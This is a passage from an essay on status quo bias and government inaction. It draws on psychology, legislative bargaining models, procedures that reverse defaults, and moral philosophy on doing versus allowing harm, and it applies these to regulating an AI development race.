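However, fear of punishment cannot explain why more than a quarter of takers let the time run out when nobody could punish them. Some may have been slow, and others may have felt better about not clicking. When asked afterwards, participants also predicted an average deduction of 21 cents for letting the time run out and 23 cents for taking 90 cents, a saving of 2 cents that would not have made up for losing 5. Takers may have cared about disapproval as well as money, or the threat of punishment may have made some of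 them hesitate until the 15 seconds were up. The follow-up does not rule out hesitation, since a person who merely hesitated would have had no reason to choose the 85 cents openly.

The rival view is that people who favour omissions are making a mistake. In *Moral heuristics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein includes the distinction between acts and omissions among the moral short-cuts that usually work well but sometimes produce errors, which then affect law and policy. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, explain that this short-cut often works because people may fail to act out of ignorance, whereas harmful acts usually involve more effort and worse motives. These reasons are weaker for a regulator whose staff have already explained the danger, so excusing that regulator as readily as an ignorant bystander misapplies the short-cut.

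Comparing options can weaken the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) reports two studies in which participants judged policies that either harmed a resource to prevent a greater harm or allowed the greater harm. When participants judged a harmful policy on its own, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules against such harm. When they judged both policies together, the total harm affected their approval, but the difference between doing and allowing did not. Similarly, DeScioli and colleagues found that when students judged the active version of a story first, the gap between acts and omissions disappeared for 4 of the 12 offences.

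If people drop the distinction between acts and omissions once they compare the options, they may not believe in it on reflection. Side-by-side comparison may exaggerate the distinction mainly in stories such as the tennis one, where both versions end with the same harm.

The two explanations imply different remedies. An official who stays silent to avoid blame already understands the situation. Training in decision-making would not change what he gains from silence, but a public record might. An official who has overlooked the harm from waiting would benefit more from a written comparison of the expected harms of acting and not acting. Each explanation is probably true of some people. Participants in the vaccination experiments faced no threat of punishment, so blame avoidance is unlikely to be the only cause, although people may carry habits from public life into a private questionnaire.

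### Requiring people to choose

Employers and health companies have tried removing the preset answer that people accept by doing nothing, so that each person has to say yes or no. This is called active choice.

In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large US financial company that used active choice by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form on which they chose whether to join the company's retirement savings plan. The company then moved to a telephone system, and employees who did not call stayed out of the plan. Three months after being hired, 69 percent of employees under the old system had enrolled, compared with 41 percent under the new one.

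The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. Many employees under the telephone system had apparently wanted to join but kept putting it off. Requiring a decision mostly brought forward a choice that employees would have made anyway. Those who faced the deadline do not seem to have chosen carelessly, since their savings rates were close to those that similar employees reached after 30 months under the telephone system.

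The company did not assign employees to the two systems at random, and it changed other features of the plan at the same time, such as allowing loans. Carroll and colleagues think those changes made the plan more attractive, in which case the true effect of active choice was larger than the measured one. They could not separate the effect of active choice from the effect of replacing paper with a telephone.

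About 95 percent of new employees returned the form, even though there was no real penalty for ignoring it. It came in a packet with other forms that the law required, and the personnel department sent reminders. Employees who still did not respond stayed out of the plan by default, but the company did not advertise this.

According to Carroll and colleagues, active choice works best when people have very different needs and tend to procrastinate. A good default is better when whoever sets it understands people's interests better than they do. Automatic enrolment can raise participation by more than 50 percentage points, compared with 28 points from active choice at this company. A legislature that wanted a particular outcome would therefore probably get more from changing the policy default than from requiring a decision.

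#### Wording the alternatives

The wording of the choice can matter more than the requirement to choose. In a method called enhanced active choice, the form also states what a person gives up by refusing. Keller, Harlam and colleagues tested this method in *Enhanced active choice* (2011) on 110 employees of an educational institution, who could ask for a reminder to get a flu vaccination. The table shows how many wanted the reminder.

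| Form of the question | Share who wanted a reminder |
|---|---|
| Tick a box to receive a reminder. | 45% |
| Tick a box to refuse a reminder. | 52% |
| Choose between wanting and not wanting a reminder. | 52% |
| Choose between wanting a reminder and wanting to remind yourself. | 93% |

The neutral choice did no better than presetting the reminder, but the version that pointed out the work involved in refusing did far better. People who had to choose also expected more regret if they failed to get vaccinated, and this partly explained the higher number of requests. In a smaller study of 55 employees, 42 percent said they would get vaccinated when they could tick a box, 62 percent when given a neutral choice and 75 percent when given an enhanced one. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

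Keller and colleagues then tested the method on customers of a US company that manages prescriptions. Customers could order each refill themselves or have the company send refills automatically. In a recorded telephone message to about 10,000 people, enhanced active choice raised enrolment in automatic refills from 15.7 to 32 percent. On a website with about 11,000 users, it raised enrolment from 12.3 to 21.9 percent. Website users in the enhanced group could not leave the page without choosing, while the others could ignore the offer.

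These trials compared enhanced active choice only with an ordinary invitation, so they do not show what a neutral required choice would have achieved. In the telephone trial, even the ordinary message included a prompt to press 1 or 2, and the wording may have produced much of the difference. Few people regretted enrolling. About 22 percent of telephone customers later left the scheme, whichever message they had heard. On the website, 15 percent left after enhanced active choice and 10 percent after the ordinary invitation.

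Effects on behaviour can be much smaller than effects on clicks and intentions. ideas42's *Enabling Healthy Choices* (2022) describes a trial of emails inviting New York City employees to get a flu vaccination. An email using enhanced active choice doubled the click-through rate to the registration site but raised vaccinations at workplace clinics by only 5 percent. Government officials required to choose might similarly fill in the form but change little else.

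### Policies that seem settled

Making a decision visible can also increase support for whatever the government decides. People tend to become more favourable to a policy once it takes effect. *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (Association for Psychological Science, 2018) describes three field studies by the psychologist Kristin Laurin in which people's views changed within days. San Francisco residents viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favourably just after it began than just before. Americans, including those who had preferred another candidate, became more positive about Donald Trump's presidency in the three days after his first inauguration. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers there recalled smoking less in those places before the ban than they had reported at the time.

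Laurin calls this rationalisation, meaning that people find reasons to feel better about something they now have to live with. The evidence from San Francisco is thin because Laurin surveyed only 29 residents before the ban and 50 afterwards, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The inauguration study is stronger because it followed the same people over time and Laurin preregistered the analysis. The effect also varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage produced a smaller change in attitudes.

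Describing a policy as certain can change people's views of it before it takes effect. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told some students that their government had decided to lower city speed limits and that the change would definitely happen. Others read that it still needed a majority vote, which it would probably get. Compared with students who had heard nothing about a decision, those told the change was certain liked lower limits more, while those told it was probable liked them less. Both effects came from students who drove often.

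In a second experiment, researchers asked 258 Americans about a ban on using mobile phones while driving. Participants attached less importance to using a phone at the wheel when the ban was certain and would apply to them, but more when it had even a small chance of failing. A similar ban in India produced neither reaction.

Both experiments concerned restrictions, so they are only indirect evidence about a technology that people feel unable to stop. Laurin and colleagues extend the idea to politics, suggesting that citizens rationalise a regime while it seems permanent and may turn against it after seeing similar regimes fall. By analogy, people may play down a technology's disadvantages when they hear that it is inevitable, and may become less accepting of it if they learn that a vote is coming.

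### A signed decision not to regulate

The closest government equivalent of the button would be a document in which a named official decides to leave a technology alone. A minister might sign a statement that developers may continue without a licence for another year, giving the reasons and the alternatives the ministry rejected. A legislature could hold a recorded vote on the same question. A law could require an agency to choose from listed options by a certain date, which would resemble active choice.

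Governments already produce some documents of this kind. For example, Trump signed the June 2026 order containing the licensing disclaimer, although the order does not make licensing a separate decision.

There appears to be no controlled test of these measures on officials. The studies of judgement and punishment used students and volunteers, and the trials of active choice concerned people's own savings and medicines. Researchers could run a cheap first test by describing a product that harmed people, telling some participants that the regulator had never examined it and others that the regulator had signed a decision to allow it, and comparing how much each group blamed the regulator. Showing that officials act differently would be harder, and might require a government to introduce signed decisions in some randomly chosen agencies before others.

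The button experiments suggest that the public would blame an official more for a signed decision than for silence. That could encourage officials to examine a danger sooner, but it could also make them too cautious, because critics can trace an injury to the signature that allowed the product, while the losses from a refusal to sign may go unnoticed, as Thierer warns. Officials could also try to avoid the duty, for example by passing the decision to a committee.

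People would also dispute the wording. "Allow developers to continue" and "accept the risk of an accident" could describe the same decision, and Keller and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of phrase might affect the outcome. A form could state the expected downsides of both options, but opponents would still disagree about what they were.

A signed decision might also make the existing policy harder to change, because officials would have a past decision to defend and citizens might accept the policy as settled. If the document gave a date for the next decision, people would have less reason to treat the policy as permanent.

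## How the result of no vote shapes what legislatures pass

Legislators can keep a rule that most of them dislike even if none of them is biased towards inaction. When they vote on a proposal, they compare it with the reversion point, the policy that applies if the proposal fails. The reversion point is usually the existing law, but it can be something else, such as a budget of zero.

### The agenda-setter model

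*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models votes in which one person or group controls the proposal. In a typical case, a school superintendent, the "agenda setter", asks local residents to approve a budget. Residents can only vote yes or no, and if most vote no, the budget defaults to a fallback level called the reversion point. The superintendent wants the largest budget that will pass.

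The same reasoning applies to rules on a technology. Suppose strictness runs from 0, meaning no rules, to 100, meaning a ban, and each legislator prefers whichever policy is closer to her ideal. The legislator in the middle, whose vote decides the result, wants 50. Only the committee chair, who wants 90, can make a proposal. If the reversion point is 40, it is 10 points too lax for the deciding legislator, so she will accept anything up to 60, which is 10 points too strict. The chair proposes 60 and wins. If the reversion point is 20, she will accept anything up to 80, so the chair gets 80.

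In general, let *m* be the deciding legislator's ideal, *q* the reversion point and *p* the proposer's ideal. If *q* is below *m* and *p* is above it, the policy that passes is

*x* = min(*p*, 2*m* − *q*)

If any legislator could make a counter-proposal, the result would be 50 in both cases. The chair gains from a lax reversion point because the deciding legislator has more to lose from a no vote. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, even though the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. Voters may even be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because a no vote then does less damage.

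A chair can also use this power to block change. Suppose the existing rule is 20 and the chair wants 10. Every change that a majority would accept makes the rule stricter, so the chair proposes nothing. The rule stays at 20 although the deciding legislator wants 50. Nobody in this legislature has status quo bias, though an observer might suspect it.

The reversion point matters less if the chair can keep making proposals. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) modelled a chair who makes a series of proposals, each put to a vote against the policy that the previous vote left in force. When policy has enough dimensions, as when legislators divide money among many districts, the chair always gets her favourite outcome, whatever the original default was.

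### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their model on school districts in Oregon. The state used each district's 1916 budget to calculate how much the district could spend without voters' approval. This amount, the reversion point, therefore varied widely between districts for reasons that current officials could not control, and in many districts it was zero.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 school districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They estimated that officials had a stronger threat when voters believed that rejecting the budget would leave schools with less than $211 per student, because schools might then have to close. Districts just below this threshold proposed spending 14.3 percent more than districts just above it. A few districts did close their schools for several months after voters rejected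 a budget.

Other results did not fit the simplest version of the model. If officials had known exactly what voters would accept, every budget would have passed narrowly at the first attempt, but 42 of the 111 failed. After the defeat, officials in 19 of those 42 districts proposed the same budget or a slightly larger one. Voters also seemed almost unaware of state grants to their schools. This helped the officials by making the reversion point look worse than it was.

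Oregon later changed the rule. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose budget failed could still spend at least as much as in the previous year. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with what would happen if the budget failed. The result is especially useful because the same state had two reversion rules within a few years.

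The model fits some districts better than others. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts in New York and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed roughly what the median voter wanted. Stevens and Mason (1996) reported in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* that large districts in Oregon also relied on low reversion budgets between 1981 and 1986.

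### Vetoes and the gridlock interval

In many legislatures a simple majority is not enough to change the law. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a president's veto. Political scientists call anyone who must agree to a change a "veto player."

Suppose two veto players want strictness levels of 30 and 60, and the existing rule is 45. The first will reject anything stricter and the second will reject anything laxer, so the rule stays at 45 even if most legislators want 50. Any existing rule from 30 to 60 would stay in place for the same reason, and this range is known as the gridlock interval.

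A rule outside the interval can change because both veto players want to move it in the same direction. If the rule is 20, the veto player at 30 will accept anything up to 40. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, assume that the median legislator makes the proposal. If she wants 50, she has to settle for 40. The calculation is the same as in the agenda-setter model, except that the proposer has to persuade the veto player at 30 instead of the median legislator.

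Gridlock becomes more likely as the number of veto players grows and as their aims diverge. Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Callander and Martin (2016) point out in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* that Congress still passes several hundred laws in each two-year term, many of them substantial. If the gridlock interval fully explained lawmaking, Congress should by now have moved most laws into the interval and run out of laws to change. Callander and Martin add that shifts in the interval after elections are not correlated with how much Congress legislates.

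Spending bills fit the theory better. Ryan and Minkoff found that Congress puts more substantive policy into spending bills when the gridlock interval is wide. These bills have an extreme reversion point because programmes can lose their funding if no bill passes. Legislators will accept provisions in a spending bill that they would reject in a separate bill.

### Policy drift

A rule can stay inside the gridlock interval while its effects change. Suppose a safety rule for a new technology has a strictness of 45 when it passes. Companies then develop products that the rule barely covers, and its effective strictness falls to 32. The veto player at 60 wants to update the rule, but the one at 30 refuses, because the drift has brought policy closer to what she wanted without her having to propose or vote for a weaker rule.

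If effective strictness falls to 20, both veto players want a stricter rule and the legislature can act. The veto player at 30 will accept nothing stricter than 40, so the legislature does not fully restore the original policy. If it had acted earlier, when effective strictness was 28, that veto player would have accepted nothing stricter than 32. Supporters of strict rules may therefore gain by waiting until effective strictness falls further, although harm may occur in the meantime.

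Hacker (2004) argues in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* that drift is often deliberate. In 1974, Congress passed a law on workplace benefits that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Few people noticed the clause at first. Companies then rushed to set up such plans, and states found it increasingly difficult to extend health coverage. To keep their exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from revising it.

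Hacker expects drift mainly where laws are hard to pass and existing rules are hard to put to new uses. If a rule leaves officials or companies a lot of discretion, they can adapt it to new purposes without changing the text. If legislators can pass new laws but cannot repeal a popular old one, they may add a new programme alongside it.

Callander and Martin distinguish changes in circumstances that help one side, which can lead to deadlock, from changes that harm everyone, which can lead to agreement. Inflation reduces the real value of a fixed minimum wage, but employers gain what workers lose, so the two sides cannot agree on an update. By contrast, when cars spread through American cities in the early twentieth century, they killed thousands of children, and everyone agreed that traffic laws had to change. The new laws still favoured drivers over pedestrians. In Callander and Martin's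 model, a sudden crisis brings a quick response, while slow deterioration can build up if one policymaker notices it before the others.

#### Delegation to an agency

Legislators could promise one another to update a rule as circumstances change, but whichever veto player benefits from the new circumstances will want to break the promise. Callander and Krehbiel show that legislators can solve this problem by letting an agency set the policy. The agency adjusts the policy to offset changes in circumstances, and veto players in the legislature then block attempts to overrule it.

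Suppose a rule at 45 is equally likely to become 13 points stricter or laxer in its effects. In Callander and Krehbiel's two-period model, the veto players at 30 and 60 would both rather hand control to an agency than keep the rule, provided the agency's ideal is between about 42 and 48. Because large departures from their ideals hurt them disproportionately, each accepts a policy slightly farther from its ideal on average to avoid the worst outcome.

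Technological change may weaken a rule more predictably. If everyone knew that the rule would fall from 45 to 32, the same method would give a range from about 38 to 41. The veto player at 30 would then accept only an agency laxer than the original rule, but that agency would still keep policy stricter than drift would.

### Reforms whose losers are unknown

A popular reform can also fail under simple majority rule, even without a powerful chair or any vetoes. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) illustrates this with a trade example. Of 100 workers, 40 are in industries that will benefit from freer trade and 60 are in industries that will shrink. The 40 will each gain $200. Of the other 60, 20 will move to a growing industry and gain $200 each, while 40 will lose $200 each. The reform therefore benefits 60 of the 100 workers and produces a net gain of $4,000.

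The 60 workers in the shrinking industries do not know which 20 of them will gain from the reform. Each has a one in three chance of gaining $200 and a two in three chance of losing $200, an expected loss of about $67. All 60 vote against the reform and defeat it, even though they know that a majority would be glad of it afterwards. Their choice is rational and does not depend on an unusual fear of risk.

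Uncertainty can also make voters accept a reform that most of them will regret. But once the reform passes, they learn how it affects them and can repeal it, whereas if they reject a good reform, they don't learn who would have gained. Voters can therefore undo a bad reform more easily than they can reconsider a good one they rejected, which biases outcomes towards the status quo over time.

Fernandez and Rodrik use this argument to explain a puzzle about trade reform in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Business leaders opposed the reforms, authoritarian governments imposed them anyway, and business leaders then became the reforms' strongest defenders. These cases fit the argument, but business leaders might have changed their minds for other reasons, such as wanting to please the government.

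The winners could promise to compensate the losers, but once the reform is in place, the winners may have the votes to break that promise. A later comment on the model, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), adds that a reform can create its own supporters. Once it passes, people move into the activities it rewards and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known in advance how it would affect them. This makes voters less likely to repeal an unpopular reform, but it does not help a good one pass.

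The argument applies to rules on technology if companies and workers cannot tell how a new rule would affect them. Under a permissive default, they learn about the technology's harms while the legislature does nothing, but not who would lose from regulation. The 2004 comment also applies, since companies that invest in a permitted technology gain a reason to defend the permission.

### Procedures that reverse the default

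Expiry dates and agency approval deadlines change what happens when officials do nothing. Legislatures and treaty organisations have also tried a more direct method, in which a proposal takes effect unless someone votes to stop it.

#### Military bases

Closing a US military base costs one district many jobs, while the whole country shares the savings. Members of Congress therefore have a strong reason to protect their own bases and little reason to close anyone else's. Congress dealt with this by creating an independent commission. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon Must Follow Lengthy Process to Shutter Bases, Cut Excess Military Infrastructure* (2014), the Defense Department drafts a list of closures, and the commission visits bases, holds public hearings and writes its own list. The president then sends that list to Congress or returns it for further work.

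Military base closures begin unless Congress passes a joint resolution rejecting the entire list of closures within 45 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*. Members cannot remove individual bases from the list. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents may need two-thirds of both houses. The vetoes that normally keep bases open therefore make the closures hard to stop. Members can also vote against the list to please their constituents without preventing the closures.

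Congress authorised five rounds, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, and allowed all five lists to take effect. The 2005 round was the largest, affecting more than 800 installations at an estimated cost of $35 billion, according to PolicyRisk. However, Congress must first pass a law to start each round, and lawmakers typically reject the request at least once, according to Roll Call. The Defense Department asked for another round in 2015, but Congress did not authorise it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Consideration of a BRAC Commission Report* (2015). Without that law, the default was again to keep the bases open.

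#### Shipping treaties

The International Maritime Organization is the United Nations agency for shipping. Amendments to its treaties once took effect only after a large share of member states, such as two-thirds, had formally accepted them, which caused long delays. Several treaties from the 1970s instead use "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. For most technical parts of the 1974 treaty on safety at sea, states normally have two years to object, according to Jahajee's *How does a convention comes into force*. An amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objecting states' merchant fleets make up at least half the world's tonnage.

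The procedure has regularly produced new rules. Amendments to the safety treaty adopted in June 2015 took effect in July 2017, and those adopted in May 2018 took effect in January 2020, according to the legal database i-law. Changes to the IMO's founding treaty still require formal acceptance by two-thirds of its members. One set of changes, adopted in November 1993, took effect only in November 2002, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of tacit acceptance, because governments may consider changes to an organisation's structure less urgent than updates to safety standards.

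#### Consent

Tacit acceptance can bind a state to a rule that its government never approved. Research on default effects suggests that silence is weak evidence of agreement. A small country with few maritime lawyers may also miss the deadline to object. Base closures raise a similar concern because they can go ahead without any elected legislator voting on the list.

One reply is that the states and legislators agreed to the procedure in advance and kept the right to object. They also had good reasons to agree. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Cheer Up, Americans! Gridlock and Bureaucrats Actually Improve Our Politics*, an interview about the research on drift, argues that elected politicians may delegate authority because the effects of their policies change over time. The ordinary procedure does not guarantee consent either, because a rule that drifts from 45 to 32 leaves everyone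 with a policy that no legislature passed.

This reply is stronger for technical standards than for decisions about who should bear a serious risk. It also depends on who writes the proposals, because a reversed default gives the drafters much of the power that the committee chair had in the agenda-setter model. A commission could add a few unjustified closures to a list that Congress would be reluctant to reject as a whole. Public hearings and a low threshold for objections make this harder, although too low a threshold would bring back the old delays.

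A legislature could use the same method to update the computation threshold for reporting AI models. A technical body would revise the threshold each year, and the revision would take effect unless the legislature rejected it. Legislators would still have to pass the law that set up this procedure, and those who expected to benefit from drift could refuse. They would be more likely to agree before anyone knew whether the revisions would raise or lower the threshold.

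## Whether a government is responsible for what it allows

A legislature that leaves a permissive default in place may allow harm it could have prevented. Psychology and procedure can explain why it did not act, but not whether the government is responsible for the harm. Some legal scholars argue that it is, because a government chooses a policy whether or not it passes a law. Their critics reply that allowing harm is still less serious than causing it.

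### The argument from foresight and power

Applied to a dangerous technology race, the argument for responsibility has four premises.

1. The government can foresee that the race is likely to cause serious harm if it continues under the present rules.
2. The government has the power to reduce that harm.
3. Its rules on property, contract and liability already shape the race.
4. Anyone who can foresee a harm, has the power to reduce it and helped to set the conditions for it must answer for letting it continue.

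The government must therefore justify the outcome to people by comparing the results of the policies it could have chosen. It could do this by arguing that every alternative would have been worse, but not by saying that it did nothing.

A government that has never passed a law about AI still influences, through its other laws, what developers do and what it costs them. An AI developer can stop rivals from copying its models partly because the law protects trade secrets, and it can hold a chip supplier to a contract because courts will enforce it. Liability rules determine whether the developer or an injured stranger pays for an accident.

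Sunstein and Vermeule give a prominent version of the argument in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005). They assume, for the sake of argument, a disputed estimate that each execution prevents about 18 murders. If the estimate is right, they argue, a state that refuses to execute murderers has chosen a policy that leads to more deaths, and it cannot defend that choice by calling it an omission.

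Sunstein and Vermeule's main claim is that governments, unlike individuals, always have to choose among policies for regulating other people. If a homeowner sues a factory over air pollution and loses, the court has still made a choice, because its decision gives the factory a right to pollute. They also imagine an absolute monarch who writes the entire criminal law. When her subjects kill one another, she declines to intervene on the ground that a private person is free not to act. Sunstein and Vermeule call this excuse farcical, because she made the rules that influence how many killings there are.

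Sunstein and Vermeule argue that even if governments can be guilty of omissions, the usual reasons for excusing omissions do not apply to officials. People who injure others tend to have worse characters than people who fail to help, but an official's character has little to do with whether a policy is good. A duty to help strangers would take away much of a private person's freedom, whereas officials lose no freedom when citizens ask them to act against domestic violence. A private person who neglects one stranger may be busy helping another. This reason has some force for governments too, since an agency that ignores AI may need its staff to inspect aircraft. However, an agency that gave this explanation would be justifying its inaction, as the argument requires.

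Sunstein and Vermeule stress that rejecting the distinction between acts and omissions "only begins the analysis". A government that approves a large highway project can predict that some construction workers will die, but approving it may still be right if the benefits are great enough.

### Doing harm and allowing it

*Doing, Allowing, and the State* replies that Sunstein and Vermeule attack the distinction between acting and not acting, when the relevant one is between doing and allowing harm. If a driver's car has swerved onto the pavement and he does not turn the wheel, he kills the pedestrian in its path even though he does nothing. A donor who telephones to cancel a regular payment acts, but may only be allowing a child to starve (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). So even if a government is always acting, it may only allow a particular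 harm. A state that imprisons murderers instead of executing them is acting, but it is not committing the murders that executions might have deterred.

Defenders of the distinction hold that harming someone requires a stronger justification than failing to help. In a standard example, a rescuer can reach five drowning people only by driving over someone lying injured in the road. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* holds that driving over the injured person would be wrong even for a firefighter on duty. The philosopher Warren Quinn connects the distinction to ownership of one's body. He argues that if others were allowed to injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his body would in effect belong to the community.

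The philosopher James Rachels tried to show that the distinction between killing and letting die has no importance in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same but finds his cousin already drowning, and watches him die. Rachels thought the two men equally bad. Quinn replies that an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to rescue can be equally bad, even though killing is usually harder to justify.

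Critics also question how much the third premise proves. Government decisions affect who gets killed, but so do the decisions of banks, churches and sports clubs. If a traveller trips a woman at an airport, and she misses her flight and is murdered in the lounge, the traveller did not kill her. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* concludes that a government shares responsibility for other people's wrongs only if it is involved in certain ways, such as by encouraging them or deliberately supplying the means. By this standard, a government that merely lets AI developers work without a licence would not be complicit in an accident, but one that paid them to skip safety tests probably would be.

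*Doing, Allowing, and the State* accepts that governments have duties to protect people and argues only that their duties not to harm are stronger. That difference in strength matters most when a government could protect some people only by killing or torturing others. Governments can often slow a technology race with licences, inspections and fines, which rarely injure anyone, so in those cases the distinction between doing and allowing gives them little excuse for inaction.

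In *No, capital punishment is not morally required*, the law professor Carol Steiker does not dispute the general premise that government is a special kind of moral agent. She objects to extending the argument from civil regulation to criminal punishment, where the state kills on purpose. Her objection therefore barely weakens the argument about technology, which mostly concerns civil regulation. David Enoch argues in *Intending, foreseeing, and the state* (2007) that the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it has no moral significance of its own when a state acts, which is a stronger claim than Sunstein and Vermeule need.

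#### Protectors and speed limits

Youngjae Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, agrees with Sunstein and Vermeule about acts and omissions. He thinks the distinction between doing and allowing still holds but matters less when someone has a duty to protect the victims. In one of his examples, a guard in a prison camp offers to free five children if a prisoner called Sophie shoots another prisoner. Perhaps she should refuse if the children are strangers, but Lee finds the case much harder if they are her own, and he reasons that citizens are not strangers to their government either. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* rejects this reasoning, because taking a job as a bodyguard does not give anyone permission to injure bystanders.

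Lee also thinks Sunstein and Vermeule's argument proves too much. The US Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995, and several states then raised their own. One study attributed 12,545 deaths over the following decade to the repeal. Lee argues that Sunstein and Vermeule would have to say that the federal government killed these people, and that even an absurdly low speed limit might be morally required. They could answer that the benefits of fast travel should be weighed against the deaths. However, this answer appeals most to people who already judge policies by their consequences, and Sunstein and Vermeule say their argument does not depend on judging policies that way.

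Repealing a protection is harder to classify as doing or allowing harm than never introducing one. According to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, removing a protection counts as merely allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it and it either required continuing effort or was not yet working. On this view, a government that repeals a testing rule enforced by its own inspectors would merely be allowing the harm that follows. Other philosophers, including Quinn, treat every such removal as doing harm.

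### Rivals, ignorance and identifiable victims

If a government could stop its own developers but not a foreign rival's, the second premise would be only partly true, and the government would be responsible only for the part of the risk it could change. If the chance of a disaster is 10 percent when both countries race and 8 percent when only the rival does, the government is responsible for 2 percentage points. If the rival would become more reckless when racing alone, raising the chance to 12 percent, the same argument would count against stopping.

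People who cause harm themselves are not excused if a rival would have caused it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Nazi officer, Franz, who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed home, his colleague Hans would have done the same, but Franz is still the killer. Similarly, a developer whose model injures people is still to blame even if a foreign company would have released one just as dangerous.

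Two rival governments can also both claim to be powerless to stop a race between them. When each would stop only if the other did, ending the race takes both of them. Each is therefore responsible for whether it sought an agreement, since that was within its power.

A government may also fail to act because it does not know about the danger. In a passage Lee quotes, Steiker describes a mother who fails to protect her child from a boyfriend who murders the child. Her guilt depends on what she knew and wanted. The last column of the table extends the example to governments.

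| The mother's state of mind | Her offence | A comparable government |
|---|---|---|
| She did not know of the risk but should have. | Negligent homicide | Officials never ask for a basic safety test. |
| She knew of a substantial risk and disregarded it. | Reckless homicide | Officials read a credible warning and ignore it. |
| She was practically certain that the child would die. | Second-degree murder | Officials know that a product will kill people and leave it on sale. |
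| She wanted the child to die. | First-degree murder | Officials leave the product on sale so that it will kill people. |

A government is not responsible for a danger it could not have known about. However, officials may be ignorant because of their own earlier decisions, such as closing the only agency able to test a product. They would then be responsible for the closure, even if they could not have predicted the particular accident.

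Unforeseeable harm creates a problem for the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The philosophers Mogensen and MacAskill argue that almost anything people do may cause such harm in the distant future. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, people should apparently do as little as possible. Actions may be just as likely to bring unforeseeable benefits, but Mogensen and MacAskill reply that doing good does not carry a matching extra moral weight, as Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) explain in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Governments that followed this reasoning literally would neither build new technologies nor regulate them. That is a good reason to limit the distinction to foreseeable harms.

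The hardest interventions are those that would kill people whom officials could name in advance. Suppose a government could stop a dangerous experiment only by destroying a laboratory with three people inside. Sunstein and Vermeule would compare the three deaths with the number the experiment was likely to cause. They think an error in reasoning leads people to neglect "statistical" victims, whom nobody can identify beforehand. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* would give the three people in the laboratory extra protection, as it does the person lying in the road. Most modern theories that forbid killing make an exception when enough lives are at stake, but are usually vague about how many is enough.

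If a government stopped a technology race, people would more often lose money or jobs than suffer physical harm. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* applies the distinction between doing and allowing harm to a limited set of interests, such as life and bodily integrity, and leaves open whether property rights exist independently of government decisions. Investors who lose money when a government slows a race therefore have a weaker complaint than people the race would injure, although their losses still count.

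### The reversal test

Officials may accept responsibility for the pace of a technology and still insist that the present pace is right. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to check such judgements for status quo bias. Someone who thinks increasing a quantity would be bad should ask whether reducing it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they have to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

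Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people believe that raising it would have bad results overall, but most of them would not want to lower it either. They must therefore think the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were among them.

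The test can in principle apply to any quantity that varies continuously, which could include the pace of a technology. Suppose an official opposes slowing AI development by 10 percent because patients would wait longer for new medicines, but also opposes speeding it up by 10 percent because developers would do less testing. The official then has to explain why the present pace happens to be the best balance between medicines and testing. That pace results largely from investment, competition and the supply of chips, and nobody set it to achieve such a balance.

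Anyone who wants a faster or slower pace passes the reversal test. The test also has less force against people who reject only very large changes. Someone can reasonably oppose both a complete halt and a tenfold acceleration, because the best pace could easily lie between them. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they missed one way of meeting its burden of proof.

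Competition can give one country a good reason to keep its present pace. If slowing down would give a rival the lead, and speeding up would provoke the rival to cut its testing, staying level may be the best the country can do alone. But competition does not explain why both countries should keep their present pace, since they could slow down together without either gaining a lead.

#### The double reversal test

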